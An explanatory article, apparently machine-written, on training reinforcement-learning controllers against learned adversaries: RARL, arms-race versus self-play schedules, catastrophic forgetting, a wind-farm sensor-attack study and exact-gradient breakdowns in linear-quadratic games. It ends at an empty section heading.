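# Arms-Race and Self-Play Training of Reinforcement-Learning Controllers Against Adversaries: Convergence Failures and Catastrophic Forgetting

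## How is a controller trained against an adversary, and what do "arms race" and "self-play" mean?

A controller is a program that reads measurements from a machine and decides what the machine does next, such as how far to turn a wind turbine, how much thrust to give a drone's rotors, or which joint of a walking robot to bend. Engineers can train one by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator. A controller that did well in simulation can fail on the real machine, where friction may differ, sensors may drift, or someone may tamper with a signal. One response is adversarial training, in which a second network, the adversary, learns to disturb the controller and earns reward when the controller does badly. The controller, or protagonist, has to learn its task despite the interference.

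Two learners that train against each other are harder to manage than one because each network's problem changes as the other network learns. Training may cycle through the same behaviors without progress, or stall with one side far ahead. A protagonist that learns to cope with a new adversary may also lose the ability to cope with an old one, or to perform well with no adversary at all. Much of the research on these failures concerns scheduling, which means deciding when each side learns and which version of its opponent it trains against.

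### Policies, rewards and returns

A policy is a rule that takes in what the controller observes and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. After each action the simulator returns a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. For a wind-farm controller, this might be the extra power it produced over ordinary operation. Rewards add up over an episode, which is one run of the task. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 per cent of its original value. The average of this sum over many episodes is the expected return, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise it. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues,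 2024) surveys the ways an adversary can lower the expected return, which include falsifying what the policy observes and changing how its surroundings behave.

Several systems in later sections learn by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between running the current policy to collect a batch of experience and updating the policy's weights in several passes over that batch. It removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction per batch, typically 20 per cent, because larger changes can wreck the policy.

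PPO is an on-policy method, so it learns from a batch of experience that the current policy has just collected, then discards the batch and collects a new one. In adversarial training, this means the network trains only against the opponents in its latest batch, and nothing in the update preserves its ability to respond to earlier ones.

### The game between protagonist and adversary

Write μ for the protagonist's policy, ν for the adversary's, and J(μ, ν) for the protagonist's expected return when the two meet. In a zero-sum game the adversary's reward at each step is the protagonist's reward with the sign reversed, so the adversary's expected return is −J. The protagonist's problem is then

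max over μ of [ min over ν of J(μ, ν) ],

which means finding the policy whose worst case is least bad.

An invented example shows what a solution looks like. A controller, the protagonist, has two sensors, A and B, and must rely on one of them for a whole episode. An adversary can falsify one of the two. The entries are the protagonist's return.

| | Adversary falsifies A | Adversary falsifies B |
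|---|---|---|
| Controller relies on A | 2 | 10 |
| Controller relies on B | 8 | 4 |

A best response is the policy that does best against a fixed opponent or a fixed mixture of opponents. If the adversary always falsifies A, the controller's best response is to rely on B, which gives a return of 8 instead of 2. If the controller relies on A, the adversary's best response is to falsify A, which cuts the return from 10 to 2. In each of the four cells, one side would gain by switching, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

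Randomising solves this. A controller that relies on A one time in three and on B two times in three averages 6 whichever sensor the adversary falsifies, since ⅓·2 + ⅔·8 = 6 and ⅓·10 + ⅔·4 = 6. An adversary that picks its target by a fair coin likewise holds the controller to an average of 6 whichever sensor the controller uses. Neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, and 6 is the value of the game. With randomised policies, the controller averages 6 whichever side commits first. If each side had to choose a single sensor, the controller would get only 4 if it committed first and 8 if the adversary did.

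Exploitability is how much a policy loses relative to that value against an opponent trained specifically to beat it. Always relying on A has a worst case of 2, so its exploitability is 4. Always relying on B has an exploitability of 2. Choosing between the sensors with a fair coin has a worst case of 5 and an exploitability of 1, and the one-third mixture has an exploitability of zero.

Nobody can write out such a table for a drone, because its possible policies are all the settings of a neural network. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a weaker notion for such cases, the ε-best response, which comes within a tolerance ε of the best possible reply. An adversary that learns by reinforcement learning is at most an approximate best response. A better adversary could therefore do at least as much damage, and a protagonist can look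 robust merely because its adversary learned poorly.

Real systems also depart from the zero-sum assumption. Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026), in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, trained a drone with a net to catch a second drone that learns to escape. The pursuer gains exactly as many points for a catch as the evader loses, but both lose points for crashing or colliding, and only the evader loses points for flying near the walls. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePE*, likewise add penalties for speeding and for leaving the arena to a zero-sum reward. In such games, one side's gain need not be the other's loss, and the outcome is no longer guaranteed to be the same whichever side commits to its strategy first.

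### Training in turns: the RARL algorithm

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) described a procedure called RARL, which is a convenient reference point for the other schemes. It starts from the idea that an error in the simulator affects a robot much as an extra force would. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for example, the robot's feet meet an extra force opposing their motion. Instead of requiring researchers to list every parameter that might be wrong, RARL lets an adversary push the robot and learn which pushes make the robot perform worse.

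1. Give both networks random starting weights.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run a batch of episodes in which both policies act, keep the protagonist's actions and rewards, and update the protagonist. Do this N_μ times, with fresh episodes each time.
3. Freeze the protagonist that results. Run new batches, keep the adversary's actions and its sign-reversed rewards, and update the adversary, N_ν times.
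4. Go back to step 2, and stop after N_iter rounds.

Freezing one side simplifies training because that side becomes part of the other's environment, so standard learning methods apply. Gavin and Bronz (2026) make the same point about the frozen opponents in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The order of the steps is slightly asymmetric. In each round, the protagonist trains against the previous round's adversary, and then the adversary trains against the updated protagonist, so the adversary is the last to train when the loop ends.

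Pinto and colleagues write that the sequence repeats "until convergence", but their pseudocode contains no test for convergence. It runs a preset number of rounds and returns the final two policies. They acknowledge that finding the exact equilibrium would take too much computation, and aim for policies whose return approaches the equilibrium value. The block lengths N_μ and N_ν are free choices, and their ratio affects how strong the adversary becomes, as does the force it may apply. At zero force RARL reduces to ordinary training, and with enough force the adversary can always prevent the task, which leaves the protagonist nothing to learn from.

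The 2017 test used five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: balancing a pendulum on a cart, and moving four simple jointed bodies forward. The adversary pushed on the pendulum, the swimmer's middle, the hopper's foot, both of the walker's feet, or the torso and feet of the half-cheetah (a flat two-legged runner). Both sides learned by Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that puts an explicit limit on how far each update may move the policy. The comparison was with TRPO and no adversary. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starts, for 100 iterations on the pendulum and 500 on the other tasks. The best policy from each method, tested without disturbance, earned these returns (mean ± one standard deviation):

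| Task | Trained without adversary | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

The paper's claim that RARL beats the baseline even with no adversary present holds on all four locomotion tasks when results are averaged over all 50 runs, but on only two for the best policy. RARL's best policy scored about 7 per cent higher than the baseline's on HalfCheetah and 8 per cent higher on Walker2d, but about 1 per cent lower on Swimmer and Hopper. RARL policies also performed better than the baseline when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the floor's friction, and when they trained a new adversary against the finished, frozen protagonist. That last test is the closest the experiments come to measuring exploitability.

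The paper's other main claim is that RARL "improves training stability". Its evidence is a ranking of the 50 runs from worst to best, which shows that more of the random starts ended in a good policy when training included an adversary. Stability here means consistency from one run to the next, which is useful when a single run is slow or costly. The ranking provides little evidence about whether the protagonist and the adversary ever converged.

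### One scale, and several names

The block lengths in RARL determine how closely together the two sides learn. When the blocks are long, each side trains until it has something close to a best response to a frozen opponent. This is arms-race training, in which each side learns only against the other's latest frozen version and never meets the earlier ones again. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) used turns of 250,000 simulated time steps. When each block is a single update, the two sides learn almost simultaneously. Concurrent self-play goes further, with two separate networks learning at the same time in one loop, from episodes they share.

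A second setting determines which opponents the learner trains against. Arms-race training and concurrent self-play both use only the latest. Other methods store earlier versions in an opponent pool and draw from it, and Zhang and colleagues classify the methods by the rule for drawing. Fictitious self-play draws uniformly from the whole history. Another rule uses a number δ between 0 and 1 to set how much of the history to draw from. At δ = 1 it uses only the latest opponent, at δ = 0.5 roughly the newer half of the history, and at δ = 0 all of it. Prioritised versions give more weight to opponents with particular results against the learner. Quick and colleagues call their version of a pool Synthetic Self Play (SSP) and include ordinary random sensor noise among the opponents. A pool of frozen policies differs from a population, in which several adversaries keep learning at the same time.

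Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues define self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. That definition suits chess or Go, where both sides have the same moves, but not a controller that steers turbines and an adversary that falsifies their sensors, because the two have different jobs and cannot be copies of one another. Tang and colleagues, who train drones for pursuit and evasion, update the latest pursuer and the latest evader synchronously, and describe this concurrent self-play as a minimal "arms race". In Gavin and Bronz's account of self-play, each side periodically freezes while the other adapts, and then the roles swap. Quick and colleagues call this alternating scheme an arms race. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *MatrixWorld*, use "arms race" for any process driven by mutual counter-adaptation, without implying a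 particular schedule.

Papers use "prioritised" in opposite senses. Gavin and Bronz choose opponents more often the harder the learner finds them, whereas Tang and colleagues describe a pursuer that concentrates on evaders it already beats well.

These training schemes may behave differently, so a result about "self-play" carries over from one paper to another only if the training loops match. It is usually enough to compare whether the opponent's weights change while the learner is collecting its batch, and whether the learner ever faces old opponents again.

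### What "converged" could mean

Researchers use at least three tests for whether such a process has settled, often without saying which. They may check whether the weights of both networks have stopped changing, whether the mutual score (the return when the current protagonist plays the current adversary) has leveled off, or whether the protagonist's exploitability has fallen to nearly zero. Only the third test gives direct evidence of how the protagonist would perform against an opponent it has not met.

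In the two-sensor game, a controller can have a steady average score and still be highly exploitable. Suppose it always relies on A, and the adversary's learning has stalled at choosing which sensor to falsify with equal probability. The average score stays at 6, which is exactly the value of the game. Yet the controller's exploitability is 4, because an adversary that learned to falsify A every time would cut the return to 2. The weights are no better a guide to exploitability. They stop changing if the engineer lowers the learning rate to zero, whatever the policies are like, and they can keep changing without altering behaviour.

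A flat score can have other causes that look harmless. Sun and colleagues cite the biologist Richard Dawkins and his co-author, who observed that the predators' capture rate in a natural arms race need not rise, because the prey improve too. They also repeat the biologists' list of possible outcomes: one side drives the other to extinction, one side reaches its own optimum first, the two reach an equilibrium, or the race cycles without end. Any of the first three could produce a flat score.

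This affects how to read published training curves. In Gavin and colleagues' drone experiment, the pursuer and evader learned concurrently for two billion simulation steps. The pursuer's return climbed, collapsed once the evader had learned to fly, and recovered when the pursuer found a new way to catch it. Such swings recurred several times before both curves flattened, which the researchers took to suggest that the pair was approaching a Nash equilibrium. They may be right, but a long lull between two swings would look the same on the plot. Distinguishing the two would require training a fresh opponent from scratch against each frozen policy. Quick and colleagues also treat a plateau as the sign of convergence, and doubt that any of the schemes they tried would ever converge.

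The choice of which policy to test also matters. Engineers normally install the last iterate, the policy that exists when training stops. Some of the theory concerns the average of all the policies produced during training, which can be much better. If a run keeps switching between relying on A and relying on B, its last iterate has an exploitability of 4 or 2, depending on when training stops, while an even mixture of the two has an exploitability of 1.

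### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier skill through later training on something else. The standard demonstration is a 1989 experiment by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, described in French's *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999), in which a small neural network learned to add. It first trained on the 17 sums of two digits from 1 to 9 that include a one, until it got all of them right. Then it trained on the 17 that include a two, without practising the ones. Within one to five passes its score on the ones fell from 100 to 20 per cent, after five more it was 1 per cent, and by the fifteenth pass the network got none of them right. People also forget a first list of word pairs when they learn a second, but gradually. French attributes the difference to the network's single set of shared weights, which also lets it generalise, because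 any change made for the new sums alters the answers to the old ones. The loss is not always as complete as it looks. A network that fails every old question can sometimes relearn the answers very quickly, though later work found cases where it could not. For a protagonist, the earlier skill is handling a previous adversary or clean conditions, with no adversary and no added noise, and the later training is against its current adversary.

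## What happened when the schemes were compared on a wind-farm controller?

Quick and colleagues compared three training schemes on a simulated wind farm of two turbines: arms-race training (Arms Race), concurrent self-play (Self-Play) and training against an opponent pool (SSP). They conclude that Arms Race worked best. Under the most damaging attack in their final comparison, the controller they selected from the Arms Race run produced 7.9 per cent more power than the same farm with no steering, while a controller trained only on random sensor noise produced 39 per cent less than the farm with no steering. But several of their other measurements favor Self-Play or SSP, and the training runs differed in more than the order in which the controller and the adversary learned.

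### Steering a wake

A turbine takes energy out of the wind, so the air behind it is slower and more turbulent. A second turbine in this wake produces less power and suffers more wear. *WindGym* (Nilsen, Quick and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual countermeasure, wake steering, in which the operator turns the upstream turbine slightly away from the wind to push its wake to one side of the turbine behind. The angle to which a turbine turns on its tower is its yaw. A turbine that faces the wind at an angle captures less energy, so steering increases total power only if the rear turbine gains more than the front one loses.

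Steering the wake can easily lose power instead of gaining it, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that without steering the front turbine produces 1.0 MW and the rear one 0.5 MW, because the wake partly covers it. Turning the front turbine one way moves the wake off the rear one. The front turbine's output drops to 0.9 MW and the rear's rises to 0.75 MW, so the total goes from 1.5 to 1.65 MW, a gain of 10 per cent. Turning it by the same angle the other way moves the wake squarely onto the rear turbine. The two then produce 0.9 and 0.4 MW, a total of 1.3 MW and a loss of 13 per cent. The right way to turn depends on the wind direction, which the controller gets only from its sensors.

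In the final comparison the reward is the power gain over a farm that does not steer,

r = (P − P₀) / P₀,

where P is the combined power of the two turbines under the controller and P₀ their combined power without steering. In the example, good steering earns r = 0.10 and bad steering r = −0.13. The adversary's aim is to push this number down.

The experiments used WindGym, an open-source package from the Technical University of Denmark that connects wind-farm simulators to standard reinforcement-learning software. It can use a dynamic simulator, in which a wake takes time to travel downstream, or PyWake, a faster analytical model of the steady-state flow.

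### What the adversary may falsify

One central controller sets the yaw of both turbines from the readings they send it. The adversary alters only those readings. It can shift the reported wind speed by up to 4 m/s, wind direction by up to 10 degrees, yaw by up to 20 degrees and power by up to 0.5 MW. Each error can change by only a limited amount from one time step to the next, so the adversary has to build up a large error gradually.

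Errors in several readings can add up. If the adversary pushes the yaw and wind-direction readings in opposite directions, a controller that compares them to calculate a turbine's misalignment could be wrong by as much as 30 degrees. The adversary can also change the power reading enough to make a turbine that produces half a megawatt or less appear to have stopped.

Because the adversary can act only through the sensors, the protagonist has a safe option that the robots in Pinto and colleagues' experiments lacked. In principle it can never steer, which earns r = 0 whatever the readings show. The value of the game to the protagonist is therefore at least zero, and a controller that loses 39 per cent under attack has an exploitability of at least 39 percentage points. Since a controller can avoid losses by doing nothing, adversarial training is useful only if it produces steering that still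 earns a positive reward when some of the readings are false.

### The three runs

Each iteration lasted 250,000 time steps and produced one protagonist and one adversary. The researchers numbered both by iteration, so "Arms Race protagonist 7" is the controller from the seventh iteration.

Each iteration appears to have started from the previous iteration's weights, because Quick and colleagues describe controllers that forget how to operate in clean conditions and later relearn it. If the network had restarted from random weights each time, it would have had no earlier skill to forget, and a poor result at one iteration would have meant only that 250,000 steps were too few.

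The same number of simulated steps provides more training in Self-Play than in the Arms Race, because each step gives experience to both networks instead of only one. If both sides of the Arms Race get a full turn, the scheme needs twice as many steps for the same number of updates.

For each scheme, Quick and colleagues built a cross-evaluation matrix, a table of results for every saved protagonist against every saved adversary. The diagonal shows the results for protagonists and adversaries from the same iteration. They measured a protagonist's robustness by averaging its results over all the adversaries, and an adversary's strength by averaging its results over all the protagonists. They also tested each protagonist with no adversary and with procedural noise, which is random error generated by a fixed rule. Finally, they tested each adversary against an expert controller based on PyWake.

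### Performance without an attacker

In clean conditions, the Arms Race protagonists' performance dipped deeply, reaching its lowest point at iteration 4 and rising again after iteration 6. Quick and colleagues attribute the low point to the system forgetting the clean environment, and they also report forgetting at iterations 6 and 9. An operator who had stopped training at iteration 4 would have installed a controller that performed poorly when nobody was tampering with the system.

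SSP scored highest in nearly all iterations. Some of that lead may come from its pool of training opponents, which included ordinary noise. The other two schemes did not train against ordinary noise. Despite this pool, the SSP protagonist lost its ability to operate in clean conditions after iteration 8, while the Self-Play protagonist did not.

Self-Play's protagonists got worse after the first iteration and then slowly recovered. They never collapsed suddenly, as the Arms Race's protagonists did, but they were losing badly to their own adversaries. A controller can perform acceptably without an adversary and still be easy to attack, so its performance has to be measured both with and without one.

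These curves show when performance fell, but not why. Forgetting is a plausible explanation when a controller did well, got worse after more training against an adversary, and then improved. A protagonist might also learn to give up some performance in clean conditions because cautious steering earns more reward when the readings may be false. The Arms Race controller later did well in clean conditions and also withstood attacks, which is evidence against this second explanation for its dip at iteration 4.

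### Whether training settled

Quick and colleagues looked for a plateau along the diagonal of the matrix. Only Self-Play reached one, with the adversary dominating the protagonist. The Arms Race and SSP scores were still changing when training ended.

Self-Play's plateau was probably not a Nash equilibrium. At an equilibrium, the protagonist cannot do better against its adversary by changing its policy. But the selected Arms Race controller gained at least 7.9 per cent against every adversary in the final comparison, including the strongest from Self-Play. The Self-Play protagonist could therefore have done much better against that adversary by adopting the Arms Race controller's policy, and could have avoided any loss by not steering at all. Its training had stalled at a poor policy, so the flat curve is weak evidence about whether the game has a stable solution.

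It is also hard to tell why the scores in the other two runs kept changing. The two sides could be cycling, one could still be improving, or learning could be noisy. Nine or so iterations are too few to distinguish these explanations, or to establish Quick and colleagues' view that none of the schemes is likely ever to converge.

### Which scheme produced the strongest adversary?

Quick and colleagues give two answers. Their plots of the whole training runs favor Self-Play, and their comparison of selected agents favors Arms Race. The tests put the adversaries against different opponents:

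| Test | Protagonists the adversary faces | Strongest adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the expert | The PyWake expert, the same for all schemes | Self-Play |
| Average within a scheme | All protagonists from the adversary's own scheme | Self-Play, by a wide margin |
| Comparison of selected agents | The best protagonist from each scheme, and the noise-trained controller | Arms Race |

An adversary's average score within its own scheme depends on both its strength and the weakness of its opponents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Self-Play adversary holds Self-Play protagonists to −20 per cent and Arms Race protagonists to +15 per cent, while an Arms Race adversary holds the same two groups to −30 and +8 per cent. The Arms Race adversary does more damage to both groups. But if each adversary is tested only against protagonists from its own scheme, the Self-Play adversary scores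 −20 and the Arms Race adversary +8, so the Self-Play adversary looks far stronger. Something like this may have happened in the study, because Self-Play's adversaries had come to dominate their protagonists.

Testing every adversary on the PyWake expert removes that problem, since they all face the same controller. Self-Play's adversaries still did the most damage. The Arms Race and SSP adversaries did less damage to the expert as training went on, and ended up less harmful than they were after the first iteration. Quick and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, but it could equally be specialisation, because these adversaries were never trained to beat the expert. An attack that exploits a particular behaviour of the latest Arms Race protagonist may not work on a controller that lacks it.

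The expert may also be a poor guide to how much an adversary would harm a learned controller. If the expert chooses its yaw angles from wind speed and direction alone, false power readings will not affect it, but such readings were part of the attack that defeated the noise-trained controller.

The comparison of selected agents also tests every adversary against the same learned controllers, and the Arms Race adversary was the most formidable. This result covers a single adversary picked from a run, whereas the plots that favor Self-Play follow the adversaries through all the iterations. The results are compatible because the Self-Play run may have produced strong adversaries more consistently, while the Arms Race run may have contained the one that did the most harm to these particular controllers. The evidence does not show that either scheme generally makes stronger adversaries.

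### The selected controllers under attack

For the final comparison, Quick and colleagues took from each scheme the protagonist with the best average score against that scheme's own adversaries. They tested these protagonists and the controller trained on procedural noise against the selected adversaries in five standard wind conditions. In its worst result, the Arms Race controller still gained 7.9 per cent, while the noise-trained controller lost 39 per cent and another controller lost 32 per cent in theirs.

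In one recorded attack that caused such a loss, Self-Play adversary 6 made the rear turbine's power appear to be zero and falsified other readings. The noise-trained controller responded by ordering extreme yaw angles, which the researchers judged would probably break a real turbine. The reward counts only power, so it does not include such damage. Against the same adversary, Arms Race protagonist 7 produced 15.76 per cent more power than the farm without steering.

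Random noise seldom produces a combination of errors that all mislead the controller in the same direction, so a controller trained on noise gets little practice against such combinations. A learned adversary can find one and time it to do the most harm. The 47-point gap between the two controllers' worst cases is good evidence that training against a learned adversary can help. It is weaker evidence that Arms Race is better than the other two schemes, because the noise-trained controller never faced a learned adversary.

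"Worst case" here also means only the most damaging of a few saved adversaries, with results averaged over the test conditions. A controller could gain 15 per cent in four of the inflows, lose 20.5 per cent in the fifth, and still average 7.9 per cent. Since a more damaging attack might exist, the 7.9 per cent is an upper limit on what the controller can guarantee in these conditions.

### How far the ranking can be trusted

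Quick and colleagues warn of "a great deal of seed-to-seed variability" and expect that other seeds would almost certainly give different results. A seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, and it determines the network's initial weights and the random events in training. Each scheme is represented by one sequence of numbered agents, so different seeds could explain a difference between two schemes.

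Such differences can be large even without an adversary. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, changing only the seed. On the pendulum swing-up task, 30 per cent of the runs failed, and the scores formed two separate clusters. If training on the wind farm failed as often, the chance of at least one failure in three runs would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. The failure rate for wind farms is unknown and could be much lower, but one run per scheme is not enough to distinguish a bad scheme from an unlucky run.

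A few more seeds might not be enough. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with safety constraints, used 20 seeds in each of eight environments. With only three seeds, the methods' uncertainty bands overlapped for most of training, so their ranking was unclear. On two tasks, three seeds happened to agree closely and gave a narrower band than all 20 did, so a small sample can also make results look more certain than they are. Going beyond five seeds added little on most tasks, which suggests that a useful repeat of the wind-farm comparison would not need a very large number of seeds.

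Seed variability undermines the ranking of the schemes more than the individual findings, which are about particular trained controllers. Arms Race protagonist 7 withstood the attacks in the test, and an adversary made the noise-trained controller perform much worse than no control at all. A single run is not enough to establish how often Arms Race training would produce a controller like protagonist 7.

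Choosing the best agents after training adds to the difficulty. If nine controllers are equally good and each test score contains an independent random error, the highest score will on average be about one and a half standard deviations too high. All three schemes had this advantage, but it is largest when scores swing widely, as they did in the Arms Race run. Testing the selected controllers against adversaries from other schemes reduces the problem, because those results played no part in the selection, but a selected controller still need not be typical of its run. An engineer who followed the Arms Race recipe and kept the last iterate might get a controller quite different from protagonist 7.

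The training set-ups also differed in the number of parallel simulator copies (six for some of the training, one for the rest) and in rollout size, which is how many steps PPO collects before each update. For example, with rollouts of 1,000 steps per copy, an iteration of 250,000 steps would give PPO about 41 updates on batches of 6,000 steps with six copies, or 250 updates on batches of 1,000 steps with one. Larger batches can cover more varied wind conditions, while smaller ones let the policy change more often.

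Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, measured how much this can matter. They trained PPO on ten Atari games, with five seeds and a fixed batch of 1,024 steps. Collecting the batch from 128 copies of the game for 8 steps each gave better results than collecting it from 8 copies for 128 steps each. With more copies, learning was also steadier and the networks had fewer inactive units. Atari games differ from wind farms, and these experiments had no adversary, so they cannot show how much of the gap between Quick and colleagues' schemes came from data collection. They do show that the number of copies alone can change the outcome, so a fair comparison would use the same number for every scheme.

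The small set of test adversaries may be the most serious limit on the claim of robustness. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained six kinds of robust controller for simulated robots and attacked each with 432 versions of one learned adversary, which differed only in their training settings. They listed the most damaging 5 per cent of versions for each controller, about 22 of them, and the lists had little in common. An adversary that is very damaging to one controller may therefore be nearly harmless to another, so an adversary trained in a different run is a weak test.

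They also found that an average over adversaries can hide disastrous failures. In one comparison of five controllers, the one with the best mean and median lost almost all its performance under some attacks, while a lower-ranked controller never failed so badly. Quick and colleagues selected their protagonists by this kind of average, though they reported the worst result for those they selected. Andam and colleagues recommend looking at the minimum or the average over only the most damaging attacks.

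Their full test used 2,328 learned adversaries of three types against each controller. One controller had learned to make a two-legged robot walk by training in turns with an adversary, much as in the Arms Race. It scored about 5,781 undisturbed and 4,701 against the strongest of 600 adversaries of one type, but an adversary of a different type cut its score to 1,624.

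## Why can training in turns break down even when every gradient is exact?

When a wind-farm controller got worse during training, the cause could have been the schedule, an unlucky seed, or a poor estimate of the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights improves the score. In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) narrowed the possible causes to the schedule and the starting policy. They applied RARL, the alternating procedure of Pinto and colleagues, to systems so simple that a computer can calculate every gradient exactly. Training still broke down in two different ways, both of which can be explained with school algebra.

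### One number for each policy

In the simplest of these systems, the state x is a single number that measures how far a machine is from where it should be. One time step later it is

x′ = Ax + Bu + Cw,

where u is the protagonist's action and w is the adversary's disturbance. A is the factor by which the deviation grows if neither side acts, and B and C determine how strongly each side can move it. The cost of a step is

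Qx² + R_u u² − R_w w².

Q sets the penalty for being off target, R_u the penalty for the protagonist's effort, and R_w the penalty for the adversary's effort. The protagonist tries to minimize the total over all future steps, and the adversary tries to maximize it. The minus sign discourages the adversary from using more effort than the damage justifies. Because the game is zero-sum, it also counts the adversary's effort in the protagonist's favor.

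Control theorists call this the linear-quadratic case. Each side's policy is proportional to the state, u = −Kx and w = −Lx, so each is a single number, K or L. This restriction costs neither side anything at the equilibrium, according to a result that Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi (2019) cite in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games*. Putting the two policies into the equation gives

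x′ = ax, with a = A − BK − CL.

A pair of policies is stabilising if a lies between −1 and 1, so that the deviation dies away. K is stabilising on its own if this holds with L = 0. After t steps the state is aᵗ times its initial value, and each step costs (Q + R_u K² − R_w L²) times the squared state. Adding up the steps gives a geometric series, so the total cost per unit of squared initial state is

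(Q + R_u K² − R_w L²) / (1 − a²).

The formula holds only while the loop is stable. When the loop is unstable, the formula can return an ordinary-looking number even though the true cost is infinite. With several state variables, the letters stand for matrices and a matrix equation replaces the fraction, but the same warning applies.

Zhang, Hu and Başar's example has A = 2.7, B = −0.45, C = −0.15, Q = 1, R_u = 1 and R_w = 2.0736. Left alone, the deviation nearly triples at every step. Since B is negative, a useful K is negative too, and

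a = 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L.

The equilibrium is K = −5.4957 and L = 0.8834. There a is about 0.36, and the total cost is about 33.97.

### An adversary with no best response

Suppose training starts with K = −4.6 and no disturbance. Then a = 2.7 − 2.07 = 0.63, so the deviation shrinks by 37 per cent per step. This looks like a reasonable controller to improve. Now freeze it and let the adversary learn. The cost is (22.16 − 2.0736L²) / (1 − (0.63 + 0.15L)²), which behaves as follows:

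| L | a | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 36.7 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 51.3 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 102.6 |
| 2.4 | 0.99 | 513 |

The loop reaches a = 1 at L = 0.37/0.15, or about 2.47, where the deviation no longer shrinks. Each step then adds 22.16 times the squared state to the protagonist's loss, while the adversary's penalty is only about 12.6 times the squared state. The adversary therefore makes a net gain of about 9.5 times the squared state at every step, indefinitely, so its total rises to plus infinity as L approaches 2.47. The adversary has no best L, because a slightly larger one always does more damage.

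Zhang, Hu and Başar ran this case with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰, and L still moved straight toward the unstable region. Smaller steps only delay the breakdown, because the exact gradient points toward that region. Once the loop is unstable, the cost is undefined, so a learner has no objective to improve.

### A protagonist that gains when the state grows

A more forceful controller avoids this problem. With K = −6.6 and no adversary, a = −0.27, so the controller overcorrects slightly and the deviation changes sign at each step as it shrinks. The adversary now has a best response, L = −2.5606, which amplifies the overshoot and raises the cost from 48.1 to 54.1. A stronger attack would reduce the adversary's net gain.

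Arms-race training would next freeze that adversary and train the protagonist. With L = −2.5606, the adversary's charge is 2.0736 × 2.5606² ≈ 13.60 times the squared state, and the protagonist's cost becomes

(K² − 12.60) / (1 − (2.316 + 0.45K)²).

| K | a with the frozen adversary | a with no adversary | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6.6 | −0.65 | −0.27 | 54.1 |
| −5 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 12.5 |
| −4 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 4.6 |
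| −3.5 | 0.74 | 1.13 | −0.8 |
| −3 | 0.97 | 1.35 | −53.7 |

With the adversary frozen, the loop reaches a = 1 at K ≈ −2.92. At each step, the state and the protagonist's effort then add 1 + 2.92², or about 9.55, times the squared state to the protagonist's cost, while the adversary's effort subtracts 13.60 times the squared state. The cost therefore falls by about 4 times the squared state at every step, and the total goes to minus infinity. The protagonist lowers its cost by letting the deviation persist, because the frozen adversary then keeps exerting effort.

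The attack also now helps the controller. It was effective against one that overcorrected, but with a gentler one it pushes the state back toward the target, so the protagonist can reduce its own effort and rely on the adversary's push. From K ≈ −3.78 onward, the loop is stable only while the adversary is present. At K = −3, removing the adversary would make the deviation grow by 35 per cent per step. The measured cost falls throughout, even after the controller can no longer operate without the adversary.

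Bu and colleagues describe both problems in general terms. In ordinary linear-quadratic control, where a single controller is penalized for every deviation, the cost rises without limit as the loop approaches instability, which keeps gradient descent inside the stable region if its steps are small enough. In the game, the adversary may benefit from a diverging state. The protagonist may benefit too if Q − R_w L² is negative (for matrices, if the corresponding matrix is not positive semidefinite), and here it is about −12.6. Bu and colleagues also point out that the cost can stay finite for some unstable pairs, so a finite cost does not prove stability.

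Q − R_w L² can be negative without causing a breakdown. At the equilibrium it is about −0.62, but the protagonist still has a best response because the penalty on its own effort exceeds the credit by the time the loop becomes unstable.

Stopping the adversary early would not necessarily help. Suppose its turn ended at L = −2. The protagonist would then have a best response, at K ≈ −3.91, but that controller is barely stable even without an adversary, with a ≈ 0.94. In the next turn, the adversary would again have no best response and could drive the cost to infinity, as with K = −4.6.

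The same system can also train without trouble if the protagonist starts from K ≈ −5.20, its best policy with no adversary. When the two sides then take turns making full best responses, the adversary moves to L ≈ 1.50, the protagonist to K ≈ −5.66, the adversary to L ≈ 0.61 and the protagonist to K ≈ −5.41. The values alternate around the equilibrium and get closer to it each time. Whether long turns work therefore depends on the starting policy, and K = −6.6 was too far from the equilibrium, even though the adversary's first turn went well.

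### The robust stability condition

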